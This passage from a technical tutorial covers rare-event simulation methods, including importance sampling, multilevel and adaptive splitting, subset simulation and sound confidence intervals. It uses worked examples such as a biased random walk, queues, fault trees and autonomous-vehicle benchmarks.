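- A method has logarithmic efficiency if ln R grows more slowly than ln(1/p). The number of runs may then increase, but more slowly than any power of 1/p.

Plain simulation has R = 1/p and meets neither criterion. Swapping the walk's probabilities gives R ≈ 2 wherever the upper end lies, so this method has bounded relative error. If the walk fails at 40 instead of 20, p drops to about 9 × 10⁻¹³. Plain simulation then needs about 10¹⁴ runs for a 10% error, while the swapped walk still needs 100, averaging 57 steps each. A method with logarithmic efficiency whose number of runs grows as the square of ln(1/p) would need four times as many runs after the same change.

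Reijsbergen extended a technique proven to have bounded relative error to stochastic Petri nets, a graphical language for describing components that fail and are repaired. High-probability cycles are a known difficulty. These are loops that the original model often completes, such as a breakdown followed by a repair. If the altered model makes such a loop rare, every pass through it increases the weight, as each downward step does in the walk with upward probability 0.9. Reijsbergen addresses this with a method based on Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest routes through a network.

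Chatterjee and Diaconis proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) that roughly exp(D(g*‖g)) runs are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, provided that ln(g*/g) doesn't vary much between failing runs. The divergence is ln(1/p) for plain simulation, which gives 1/p runs, and ln 2 for the swapped walk, which gives two. With far fewer runs than required, the estimate is very likely to be well below p, so the typical error makes a system look safer than it is.

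The threshold shows the scale of the problem but is too crude for planning. For the swapped walk, the theorem's upper bound guarantees an average error of 10% only after about 20,000 runs, although about 100 are enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to find the best constants. They prefer the divergence to the variance because a few enormous weights can dominate the variance even when they hardly affect typical estimates. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives a rare-event example with infinite variance but finite divergence.

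The walk with upward probability 0.9 is another such case. The logarithm of the weight varies widely between failing runs, so the proviso doesn't hold and we can't rely on the 13,000 runs that the walk's divergence of about 9.5 suggests. Beh and colleagues found an exact condition that needs no proviso. As the models change, p̂/p converges to 1 if and only if g*/g, divided by the number of runs, converges to zero for runs drawn from g*. Roughly, the number of runs must be much larger than g*/g for almost all failing runs.

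For the walk, failing runs with 21 or more steps down are rarer under the altered model than under the original. These runs account for about a quarter of p, and their g*/g is more than a million. An accurate estimate therefore takes more runs of the altered model than plain simulation would need, even though 89% of the altered runs fail. Beh and colleagues prove more generally that seeing many failures is necessary for a good estimate but not sufficient.

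### Long runs and many dimensions

The weight of a run is a product with one factor per random choice, so small mismatches accumulate. Suppose a run has 200 steps and the logarithm of each factor varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. By the normal approximation, the variation in the weights multiplies the mean square of the estimator's terms by about 7. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the multiplier is about 66 million.

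When a model has many dimensions, it is hard to find the right direction in which to alter it. Beh and colleagues study a standard test case with independent, normally distributed inputs, in which failure occurs when a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a limit. Suppose p is one in a million and the analyst shifts the mean of the inputs towards failure without changing their spread. According to their formulas, the best shift has a threshold exp(D) of about 5 runs. If the shift has the right length but points 30 degrees away from the right direction, the threshold is about 130. At 60 degrees it is a million, the same as with no shift.

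Many systems also fail in several ways. An altered model fitted to one kind of failure can make the others almost impossible, and the estimate then leaves them out. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) shows this with a simulated pendulum that can fall to the left or right. The cross-entropy method learned to push the pendulum in only one direction, and its estimate was about half the true failure probability.

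Their own method lets the alteration depend on the current state. At each time step, two small neural networks take the state and return the mean and spread of the next random disturbance, such as a sensor error or a change in a pedestrian's speed. Training makes these disturbances more like those in failing runs, using a smoothed definition of failure so that near misses also count. The table gives the average size of the relative error over ten trials of 50,000 runs each.

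| Simulated system | Failure probability | Plain simulation | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 9% |

Plain simulation would need about 9 million runs to reach a 6% error on the pendulum. But the probabilities used as the true values in this comparison are estimates from 10 million plain runs, with standard errors of 4% to 7%, so we can't distinguish a 6% error from a much smaller one in this experiment.

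*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) keeps the cross-entropy method but changes the family of distributions. A common choice is a mixture of several normal distributions, one for each kind of failure. In 200 dimensions, the shape of each normal distribution takes about 20,000 numbers to describe, too many to fit reliably from a batch of runs. In tests with 40 to 202 dimensions, such mixtures underestimated the failure probability by more than 99% on average. Kruse and colleagues let each distribution vary freely in only eight directions. With 30,000 runs, their average estimate was within 2.5% of the reference value on four of the five tests.

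The fifth test was a different simulation of the F-16 system, with 202 dimensions. After about 69,000 runs, the new method's estimates were on average 49% too low and varied greatly between trials. Plain simulation would have done better. The failure probability was about 6 × 10⁻⁴, so the same number of plain runs would produce about 42 failures and give a relative standard error of 15%.

More flexible families of distributions may fit complicated failures better, but the analyst must be able to compute the probability of each run as well as draw it, because the run's weight depends on that probability. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) uses normalizing flows, neural networks that transform a simple distribution into a complex one in steps that allow this calculation. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*,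 Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) first search for the failure regions and then constrain the fitted mixture to keep the variance finite, which covering those regions doesn't ensure.

A simpler safeguard is defensive sampling, which *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses to estimate how often language models make errors. The analyst draws a fraction λ of the runs from the original model and the rest from the altered one, and computes every weight from the mixture. The mixture gives each run at least λ times its original probability, so no weight can exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, matching the standard error of plain simulation takes at most about ten times as many runs, even if the alteration is badly chosen. But if the altered model never produces one kind of failure, that failure can appear only in the tenth of runs drawn from the original model, at its original rate.

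## Splitting: reaching failure through intermediate levels

Splitting concentrates the runs on states closer to failure without changing the model's probabilities. When a run reaches such a state, the simulator saves it and later starts new runs from there. In the walk example, splitting takes about 534,000 steps to reach a 10% relative standard error, compared with about 315 million for plain simulation.

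### A rare probability as a product

Choose events A₁, A₂, …, Aₘ such that each can happen only after the one before it, and Aₘ is the failure itself. Then

p = P(A₁) · P(A₂ | A₁) · … · P(Aₘ | Aₘ₋₁),

where P(A₂ | A₁) is the probability that a run reaches A₂ given that it has reached A₁. A probability of one in a million could be the product of six factors of 1/10, and a few thousand runs are enough to estimate each factor well.

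A level function defines these events. It scores every state by how close it is to failure, and each event happens when a run's score first reaches a certain level. In the walk, the score is the position. Most of the literature calls the level function an importance function and the method importance splitting.

Kahn and Harris described the idea in 1951 for simulated particles passing through matter, as Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1999) recount in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities*. When a particle entered a more important region, they split it into two that then moved independently. Each got half the original weight, so the expected total stayed the same.

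The number of copies made at each split strongly affects how many failures the simulation produces. In the walk, one starting run produces an average of one in a million failing copies without splitting, 0.25 if each run splits in two at every new position from 2 to 19, and 370 if it splits in three. With three copies, the work also grows very rapidly as the walk gets longer. Glasserman and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the best number of copies is about 1/q, where q is the probability of reaching the next level, so that on average one copy reaches it. In a queueing network with an overflow probability of 6 × 10⁻⁷, the ideal was 4.1 copies. The estimate had a margin of error of 3.5% with three or four copies and 130% with seven.

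M. and J. Villén-Altamirano introduced RESTART in 1991 for communication networks. It splits a run every time the run crosses a level upwards, even if the run has crossed that level before. A copy stops when it falls back below the level where it began, while the original run continues. RESTART weights each visit to a failure state in inverse proportion to the splitting needed to get there. It was designed for long-run averages, such as the fraction of time a buffer is full. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) points out that RESTART doesn't require all failure states to lie above the top level.

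In statistical model checking, the levels can also come from the requirement. *Verification of interlocking systems using statistical model checking* (2016), on railway signalling, uses a chain of temporal formulas, starting with the rare property, in which each formula implies the next. For example, "three barriers have failed" implies "two barriers have failed", which implies "one barrier has failed".

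### Fixed-effort splitting

Fixed-effort splitting avoids both explosion and a gradual loss of runs by using the same number of runs, N, at every stage:

1. Start N runs from the initial state. Stop each one when it reaches the first level or ends without reaching it.
2. Record the fraction that got through, and save the state in which each of these runs arrived.
3. Draw N states at random from the saved ones, with repetition allowed, and start a new run from each with fresh random numbers. Stop each run at the next level or when it ends.
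4. Repeat the second and third steps until the level is failure itself.
5. Multiply all the fractions. If no run gets through some stage, the estimate is zero.

A saved state must contain everything that affects the rest of the run, including the time left on every timer. It must also contain the monitor's memory, such as how long a request has gone unanswered. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) therefore restarts simulations from combined states of the model and the property. Every run must also be certain to end, or a stage might never finish.

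The estimate is unbiased if the analyst fixes the levels beforehand. Let h(s) be the probability that a run from state s eventually fails. After each stage, let V be the product of the fractions so far and the average of h over the saved states. At the start, V is p. A run from s must reach the next level to fail, so the average value of h on arrival there, counting zero for runs that don't arrive, is h(s). The expected value of V therefore stays the same from one stage to the next. At failure h is 1, so V is the final estimate, and its mean is p.

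*Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) credits Amrein and Künsch with a proof from 2011 and explains why existing implementations generally lose this property for processes that move continuously. A simulator that advances such a process in small time steps can miss a level crossing between two steps. Models like the walk, which change only at separate events, don't have this problem.

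### The walk, one level at a time

With one level at each whole number from 2 to 20, the walk has 19 stages. A run from position i reaches i + 1 before 0 with probability

qᵢ = (2ⁱ − 1)/(2ⁱ⁺¹ − 1).

This is 1/3 in the first stage, 3/7 in the second and 7/15 in the third, then approaches 1/2. In the product, each numerator cancels the previous denominator, leaving 1/(2²⁰ − 1), the known value of p.

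All runs in a stage start from the same position, so the 19 fractions are independent. For large N, the squared relative standard error of their product is close to the sum of the squared relative errors of the fractions:

(1/N) · Σ (1 − qᵢ)/qᵢ = 20.6/N.

Setting this to 0.01 gives N ≈ 2,060, or about 39,000 runs over all the stages, averaging about 14 steps each. This is about 590 times less work than plain simulation but 200 times more than importance sampling with the walk's two probabilities swapped.

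The exact choice of levels matters little here. With levels only at the even positions, ten stages of about 3,030 runs would be enough. The total falls to 30,000 runs, but the runs are longer, so the number of steps rises to 578,000.

If the walk fails at 40 instead of 20, failure becomes about a million times rarer, but splitting needs only four times as many runs, because the number of runs grows roughly with the square of ln(1/p). The number of steps grows by a factor of 8.5, since runs that start higher take longer to fall back to 0. Glasserman and colleagues shortened such runs by abandoning any that fell ten places below their starting level. In a queueing model with overflow at 80, this reduced the average run from 75 steps to 17 and the margin of error from 22% to 12% in the same computing time. Abandoning runs introduces a small bias, because an abandoned run might have climbed back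 up.

### Levels chosen by the runs

In most models, an analyst can't tell in advance how far apart the levels should be. Adaptive multilevel splitting, which Cérou and Guyader published in 2007, finds them during the simulation. It starts with n complete runs and scores each by the highest level it reached. The lowest score becomes the threshold. The algorithm discards every run that got no higher than the threshold and replaces each with a copy of a randomly chosen remaining run. The copy keeps that run's history up to the moment it first passed the threshold, then continues with fresh random numbers. The algorithm multiplies its estimate of the failure probability by the fraction of runs it kept, then repeats with the new lowest score as the threshold until every run reaches failure. A faster version discards more low-scoring runs at each step.

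In the walk, about two thirds of the first runs never get above 1, so they tie for the lowest score and the algorithm discards them all. The threshold then rises to 2, then 3, and so on, which gives the same levels as before and, on average, the same number of steps.

If scores are continuous and ties don't occur, the algorithm replaces one run at a time. In the ideal case, where each replacement is an independent draw from the runs above the bar, the number of replacements has a Poisson distribution with mean n · ln(1/p). Each replacement multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/n, so the squared relative standard error is about ln(1/p)/n. Estimating a failure probability of one in a million with a relative standard error of 10% then takes about 1,400 runs and 19,000 replacements.

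Using the same runs to set the levels and compute the estimate could bias it. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, proved that the estimate is unbiased in that case, however many runs the algorithm replaces at a time. The idealized case leaves out the history that a real copy shares with the surviving run it was copied from. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, extended the result to runs of Markov chains, for any level function and any number of runs.

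Subset simulation, which Au and Beck published in 2001, applies the same idea when failure depends on a set of random inputs and there may be no run to restart halfway. For a bridge with random loads and material strengths, the analyst draws a batch of inputs, scores each by how close the bridge comes to collapse, and keeps the highest-scoring tenth. The lowest score kept becomes the first intermediate level.

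Markov chain Monte Carlo then refills the batch. The algorithm proposes a small random change to an input that it kept. It rejects the change if the new score is below the bar, and otherwise accepts it with a probability chosen to preserve the original distribution of inputs. If it rejects the change, it counts the old input again. Repeating this produces new inputs that follow the original distribution restricted to scores above the bar. Each round contributes a factor of 1/10 to the estimate, so estimating a probability of one in a million takes about six batches.

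*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats subset simulation and Cérou and Guyader's method as one adaptive family, but the two don't share the guarantee of Bréhier and colleagues. The usual form of subset simulation is slightly biased because it sets each bar from the same inputs that start the chains. The bias shrinks as the batches grow.

### Why the level function decides success

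An unbiased estimator can still be badly wrong in almost every repetition. Glasserman and colleagues showed this with two queues in series, where failure means the second queue reaches length b before the system empties. They used the length of the second queue as the score. The table shows the results of runs of about 1,000 seconds each.

| Slower server | b | True probability | Estimate | Margin of error |
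|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 20 | 1.27 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4% |
| Second | 100 | 1.05 × 10⁻³⁰ | 9.73 × 10⁻³¹ | 20% |
| First | 20 | 3.82 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.85 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.9% |
| First | 60 | 3.47 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 9.61 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 73% |
| First | 100 | 3.16 × 10⁻³⁰ | 7.85 × 10⁻³² | 188% |

When the first server is the slower one, the second queue usually overflows after a long first queue builds up and then drains into it. But most runs that bring the second queue halfway to b do so with a short first queue. The simulator saves these states and restarts from them, although they rarely lead to an overflow. At b = 100 the estimate was 40 times too low.

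The ideal score is the failure probability h(s), which importance sampling also needs. Importance sampling depends on the ratios between values of h, but splitting uses only the order in which the score ranks the states. Any score that ranks the states in the same order as h will therefore work for splitting. The position in the walk does this, even though it is not proportional to h.

For years, experts wrote level functions by hand for each model. Budde, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation with Fully Automated Importance Splitting*, derived them from the model's description. The standard approach is to search backwards from the failure states and give higher scores to states that can reach failure in fewer transitions. But a search over all combined states has the same problem as exhaustive checking, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of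 modules. *Compositional Construction of Importance Functions in Fully Automated Importance Splitting* analyses each module separately and combines the scores, so the computation grows linearly with the number of modules rather than exponentially.

A fault tree is a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, and its gates determine how the scores are combined. If a gate fails only when all of its inputs have failed, its score is the sum of the input scores, each scaled to the same maximum. If one failed input is enough, the gate's score is the highest of the scaled input scores.

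*FIG* (Budde, 2020) presents a tool that derives the level function from the model and the property, then applies RESTART or fixed-effort splitting without further help from the user. The simulator `modes` can do this too. *Automated compositional importance splitting* (Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns, 2019) compared several combinations of splitting and level-selection methods in `modes` and found that RESTART succeeded most reliably when the "expected success" method selected the levels. The selection matters because every run may end before reaching the next level if the levels are too far apart, and the splitting itself takes up most of the computing time if they are too close together.

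### Taking timers into account

Counting transitions ignores the time left on the timers, which sometimes determines whether failure is possible. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a backup power supply. The system fails if mains power fails while the backup is under repair. The backup breaks down 9.8 to 12 time units after the start or its last repair, and a repair takes at most 0.1 units. Mains power fails after 18 to 20 units.

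If the timers start at 9.9 for the backup and 19.9 for the mains, the system can fail after four events: the backup breaks down, is repaired and breaks down again, and mains power fails during the second repair. If the mains timer starts at 18.4 instead, mains power fails before the backup can break down a second time, and the system cannot fail in fewer than 14 events. A level function that ignores timers gives both starting states the same score.

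The time-sensitive method also searches backwards from failure, but it records which timer values allow each event to lead there. Each set of values is defined by upper and lower bounds on each timer and on the differences between timers. During simulation, a state's score depends on the smallest number of events to failure among the sets that contain its timer values.

Dengler and colleagues tested the method on a fault tree in which four components must fail in a particular order within 1,248 time units. The failure probability is about 5.2 × 10⁻⁷, estimated from 318 million plain runs that took 30 hours. The table gives estimates and 95% margins in units of 10⁻⁷. Depth is the number of events the backward search covers.

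| Method | After 30 minutes | After 50,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 1.8 ± 3.6 | 0 |
| Splitting, timers ignored | 7.1 ± 7.0 | 0 |
| Time-sensitive, depth 6 | 5.2 ± 2.0 | 3.6 ± 4.6 |
| Time-sensitive, depth 10 | 4.3 ± 1.4 | 3.3 ± 2.6 |
| Time-sensitive, depth 22 | 11 ± 4.6 | 4.7 ± 4.3 |

The table understates the gain over plain simulation because plain simulation's margin after 30 minutes is based on a single failure. At the true probability, 5.4 million plain runs should give a margin of about 6.1, more than four times the 1.4 of the best time-sensitive version. Plain simulation would need about 19 times as long to match that version. Searching deeper doesn't help, because failure takes only ten events and the extra levels waste computing time. Dengler and colleagues designed this small model to show the method's advantage. Their margins are normal intervals, which they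 acknowledge are unsound.

The method still depended on the right combination of timer values coming up by chance. Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, avoid this by redrawing the timers' remaining times during the run. This doesn't change the model, because the time left on a timer depends only on its distribution and on how long it has already run. The score then reflects the best timer values still possible. Dengler et al. also stop runs that can no longer fail before the deadline.

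On the same fault tree, 20 minutes of plain simulation gave a margin of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. With 15 runs per level, time-sensitive splitting reduced it to 3.2 × 10⁻⁸, and the two additions together to 3.1 × 10⁻⁹. Plain simulation would need about 2,000 times as long to reach that last margin. On a larger tree whose timers have no upper limit, redrawing the timers helped ordinary level functions just as much, so the time-sensitive search was unnecessary. Two versions gave (3.2 ± 0.14) × 10⁻⁸ and (2.7 ± 0.08) × 10⁻⁸ for the same probability on that tree, so at least one of the margins is too small.

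### Splitting compared with importance sampling

The rarity of a failure doesn't hinder exhaustive checking, as *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) points out, so small models need neither splitting nor importance sampling. For larger models, splitting is often easier to apply because the analyst doesn't have to change any probabilities or compute likelihood ratios. The simulator can be a closed program as long as it can save a state and resume from it with new random numbers. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) notes that the vast majority of simulators for communication networks meet its requirements. Importance sampling can need much less computation if the analyst knows the right way to change the probabilities, as in the example of the walk.

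Splitting depends on gradual progress towards failure. Suppose each step of the walk also has a one-in-a-million chance of jumping straight to 20. An average run takes three steps, so the failure probability rises from about one in a million to about four in a million. Fixed-effort splitting with the settings above takes 534,000 steps in all, and there is a 59% chance that none of them is a jump, in which case the estimate stays near one in a million. Importance sampling handles this case easily by making the jump common.

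The same difficulty arises when failure requires one extreme value, such as a repair that takes a hundred times longer than usual. If the simulator draws the whole repair time at once, there is no intermediate state to save. Dengler and colleagues recommend changing the distribution in such cases, as importance sampling does, or calculating that part of the model analytically. An analyst who can simulate the repair day by day can instead treat each day it continues as a level.

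## How rare-event methods produce intervals that are too narrow

Analysts who use importance sampling or splitting usually report a normal confidence interval and compute its width from the same runs as the estimate. If those runs miss the failures that account for most of p, the estimate is too low and the computed standard error is too small. In plain simulation, a sample that misses every failure gives an estimate of zero, so the analyst can at least see that there may be a problem. A rare-event method can produce thousands of failures, a plausible estimate and a narrow interval that lies far below p.

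### A sampler that finds one of two routes

Suppose a system has one input with a standard normal distribution and fails if the input is above 4 or below −3.9. The upper tail has probability 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ and the lower tail 4.81 × 10⁻⁵, so the failure probability p is 7.98 × 10⁻⁵. An analyst who knows only about the upper tail draws inputs from a normal distribution centred at 4. An input x then has weight exp(8 − 4x), and half of all runs fail.

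A typical batch of 10,000 runs gives an estimate of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 2.1%. The 95% interval runs from 3.04 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.30 × 10⁻⁵. The estimate is 40% of p, which lies about 70 standard errors above it. A million runs would make the interval ten times narrower, but it would still be centred on the same wrong value.

The estimator is still unbiased. The altered distribution produces an input below −3.9 about once in 700 trillion runs, and such an input has a weight of at least 18 billion. One of them in a batch of 10,000 would raise the estimate to at least 1.8 million, although a probability can't exceed 1. The true variance of a single term is 4.8 million, while the sample variance is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹.

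Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that this pattern is general. In their theorem, the system fails above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and the sampler is centred at γ. The true relative variance grows exponentially as γ increases. But unless the number of runs also grows exponentially, the estimate settles at the probability of the upper tail alone, and the observed relative variance grows only in proportion to γ.

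The error is larger when failure can happen in more ways. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) considers samples from four equally likely letters, where failure means that one letter makes up at least half of the sample. When the sampler favoured one letter, its estimate settled at a quarter of the true probability, with a small reported error. A mixture that favoured each letter in turn gave an estimate that stayed within 2% of the true probability.

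A missed route causes little error in a typical estimate if the route is improbable enough. If the lower limit were −5 instead of −3.9, the same sampler would miss less than 1% of p, but its true variance would still exceed a million. So even an analyst who knew the true variance couldn't use it to judge how accurate a typical estimate is.

### The walk with too strong a push

In the walk example, a failing run with d steps down has 19 + d steps up. If the altered walk steps up with probability b, each such run contributes

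f²/g = (1/(9b))¹⁹ · wᵈ, where w = (4/81)/(b(1 − b)),

to the sum that determines the variance. Whether the sum is finite depends on how fast the number of possible runs grows with d.

To count them, give each position i from 0 to 20 the value v(i) = sin(πi/20). This is zero at both ends and positive at the 19 positions in between. By the addition formula for sines,

v(i − 1) + v(i + 1) = 2cos(π/20) · v(i).

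Now list all paths of a given length that start at 1 and have not yet reached 0 or 20, and add up the values of v at their end points. Extending every path by one step multiplies this total by exactly 2cos(π/20), or about 1.975. A pair of steps, one up and one down, therefore multiplies the number of paths by about 3.90 in the long run, and the corresponding terms of the sum by 3.90w. The sum is infinite if 3.90w is at least 1, which is the same as

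2√w · cos(π/20) ≥ 1.

This happens when b(1 − b) is at most 0.193, which gives the limit of about 0.74 for b. (The variance is also infinite for b below about 0.26, where the altered walk makes failure even rarer.)

The table shows what an analyst would see at b = 0.9, where 89% of runs fail, if each number of downward steps occurred as often as expected, rounded to whole runs. The true value is 9.54 × 10⁻⁷.

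| | 1,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Most downward steps in a failing run | 10 | 15 |
| Estimate | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Standard error | 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 95% interval | 1.6 to 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.1 to 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Both intervals miss p by a wide margin. The standard error hardly changes with a hundred times as many runs, when it should fall by a factor of ten, because the larger batch contains rarer runs with much larger weights. An analyst can notice this by comparing batches of different sizes. In the example with two tails, the standard error shrinks as it should, so this comparison does not reveal the problem.

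Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, explain that with too few runs, the estimate approximates the probability of a smaller event contained in the failure event. For 1,000 runs of the walk, that smaller event is roughly failure with at most ten steps down. The estimate rises towards p as the number of runs grows. The runs that contribute most to the variance can be rarer than those that contribute most to p, so the observed relative error can be small for a while. A rule that stops sampling once this error is small enough may therefore stop too early.

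### The same faults in splitting

The runs in splitting can also come from a route to failure that contributes less to the failure probability p than another route does. Suppose a system starts in mode A with probability 0.9999 and in mode B with probability 0.0001, and a run must pass six levels to reach failure. It passes each level with probability 1/10 in mode A and 1/2 in mode B. Mode A contributes 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ to p and mode B contributes 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, so p is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶.

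With 1,000 runs per level, there is a 90% chance that no run starts in mode B. All later runs then restart from states in mode A, and the estimate is about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, or 39% of p, with a computed standard error of 23%. Because the estimator is unbiased, the estimates from the other repetitions must average 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, almost seven times p. Most estimates are therefore too low, and a few are far too high. The estimates for the two queues that Glasserman and colleagues simulated have a similar fault.

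Runs in the later stages also share much of their history. In the walk with 2,060 runs per stage, the about 1,000 runs that reach 20 in the last stage descend from only about 100 first-stage runs. This is harmless in the walk because the position alone determines what can happen next. But if an early event still matters later, such as a long repair that has not finished, the last stage contains far fewer independent histories than runs. An error formula that treats the runs as independent then underestimates the error.

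Subset simulation also has this problem, because it makes each new input by slightly changing an old one. Arief and colleagues point out that the variance depends on how quickly these chains of inputs spread out, and they knew of no proof of efficiency that accounts for this.

### Experiments with cross-entropy and splitting

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, tested both methods on a problem with two normally distributed inputs and two main failure regions. In one setting, the failure probability was 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ and each method had 30,000 runs. Cross-entropy with a single normal distribution found only one of the two regions. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although the reported relative errors were mostly below 5%. Adaptive multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. Cross-entropy with a mixture of two normal distributions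 was accurate, but choosing two requires knowing how many regions there are.

In a harder problem, Arief and colleagues defined failure as five normal inputs lying outside a sphere, so failure was equally likely in every direction. Its probability was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. Cross-entropy underestimated this probability. Using more normal distributions reduced the shortfall, but the estimates were still too low with 75 of them, and the reported errors looked small after 20,000 runs.

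They also simulated a self-driving car following a human driver for 60 seconds. Fifteen random changes in the human driver's throttle determine each run. Splitting and single-normal cross-entropy gave stable estimates after 10,000 runs, but two other methods gave higher ones. The true failure probability is unknown, but the other two methods could also have missed failures, so the lower estimates are probably too low.

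### A certificate based on dominating points

Arief and colleagues' remedy, Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation, estimates an upper bound on p instead of p itself. It relies on dominating points. For normally distributed inputs, a dominating point is the most probable failing input in its part of the failure region. In a complete set of dominating points, every failing input lies beyond a flat boundary through at least one of them. Sampling from a mixture of normal distributions, one centred at each point in the complete set, prevents enormous weights.

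Finding all the dominating points is impossible if the failure region is unknown, so the method replaces it with a larger region built from test runs. This requires an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity: if an input fails, every input that is at least as extreme in all coordinates also fails. It follows that if an input is safe, everything in the box between it and the origin is safe. The procedure has four steps:

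1. Draw a first batch of inputs by any method, such as cross-entropy, and record which ones fail.
2. Take the union of the boxes below the safe inputs. Under the assumption, this whole region is safe.
3. Train a neural network to separate safe from failing inputs, then adjust its threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the union of boxes. The rest contains every failure.
4. Find the dominating points of that larger region by solving optimisation problems, and estimate its probability by importance sampling.

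The union of boxes would be enough for a valid bound, but its jagged edge creates many unnecessary dominating points. In the car example it had 5,644, compared with 42 for the network's smoother boundary. A poorly trained network raises the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

Under the resulting certificate, the estimate falls below p by more than a fraction ε with probability at most δ, and the number of runs needed grows only as a power of ln(1/p). An analyst can't determine how many runs are enough from this growth rate alone. In the experiments, the bounds held wherever the true value was known. For a random walk of ten normal steps, they were at most 2.5 times too high. For the car, Arief and colleagues report that 1,000 runs, taking about 400 seconds, are enough to assess whether the crash probability is below 10⁻⁸. They estimate that plain simulation would take 3.7 months.

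The evidence for monotonicity in the car example comes from plots that vary two inputs at a time while holding the others fixed. Monotonicity is plausible there, since harder braking by the lead driver makes a crash more likely. It fails if moderate values are the most dangerous, as when a car hits a pedestrian who crosses at medium speed but would miss a slower or faster one. The box below a safe input may then contain failures, so the upper bound is no longer guaranteed. Arief and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest learning a transformation of the inputs that makes the failure region monotone. The method also requires a known input distribution without heavy tails.

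### Bounded weights and sound intervals

If an analyst can prove that no failing run has a weight above M, the outcomes lie between 0 and M. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an interval that is sound no matter which runs the sample missed, with a width proportional to M.

In the example with two tails, suppose the analyst draws half of the inputs from a normal distribution centred at 4 and half from one centred at −3.9, the two dominating points. No failing input then has a weight above 2 · exp(−3.9²/2), or about 0.001. With 10,000 runs, the 95% interval with guaranteed coverage is roughly 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is four times as wide as the normal interval. Plain simulation would produce about one failure in the same number of runs.

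In the walk, each additional pair of steps, one up and one down, multiplies the weight by (2/9)/(b(1 − b)), which is at most 1 if b lies between 1/3 and 2/3. Swapping the two probabilities gives b = 2/3, the highest upward probability that keeps the weights bounded. Between 2/3 and 0.74 the variance is still finite, but no bound M exists.

Reijsbergen, de Boer and Scheinhardt (2016), in *Hypothesis testing for rare-event simulation*, found a similar condition for systems whose components fail and are repaired. The weights are bounded if no failure-repair pair can increase them. They applied this condition to a database system with redundant processors and disks, using an alteration that makes failures and repairs equally likely overall. The bound M was 0.0115, and the true probability was 5.03 × 10⁻⁴.

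The 95% normal interval contained the true value in 43% of repetitions with 10 runs, 89% with 100 and about 95% with 1,000 or more. The Hoeffding interval contained it every time. With 10,000 runs, one sample gave a normal interval of 4.86 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.70 × 10⁻⁴ and a Hoeffding interval of 3.72 × 10⁻⁴ to 6.84 × 10⁻⁴. A Clopper–Pearson interval from the same number of plain runs would be about three times as wide as the Hoeffding interval.

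An upper bound M on the weights helps only if M is small. After n runs, the analyst can't rule out, at 95% confidence, unseen outcomes with a total probability of about 3/n under the altered model, and each could have weight M. A method that uses only M therefore can't guarantee an upper limit much below 3M/n. If M is 1, this limit is 3/n, the zero-failure bound for plain simulation.

Defensive mixtures draw a fraction λ of the runs from the original model, which guarantees that no weight exceeds M = 1/λ. With λ = 0.1 and 10,000 runs, the lowest possible guaranteed limit is about 0.003, the same as from the 1,000 plain runs alone. In the example with two tails, if the other 9,000 runs come from the sampler centred at 4, 95% of batches still contain no failure from the lower tail. Those batches give the same estimate as before, 40% of p, with a small standard error.

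Distributions with heavier tails also make remote inputs more likely to be sampled. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses them in a cross-entropy method and tests it on a problem with three failure regions, one of which is easy to miss. But a guarantee still requires a proven bound on the weights.

### Coupling with a smaller model

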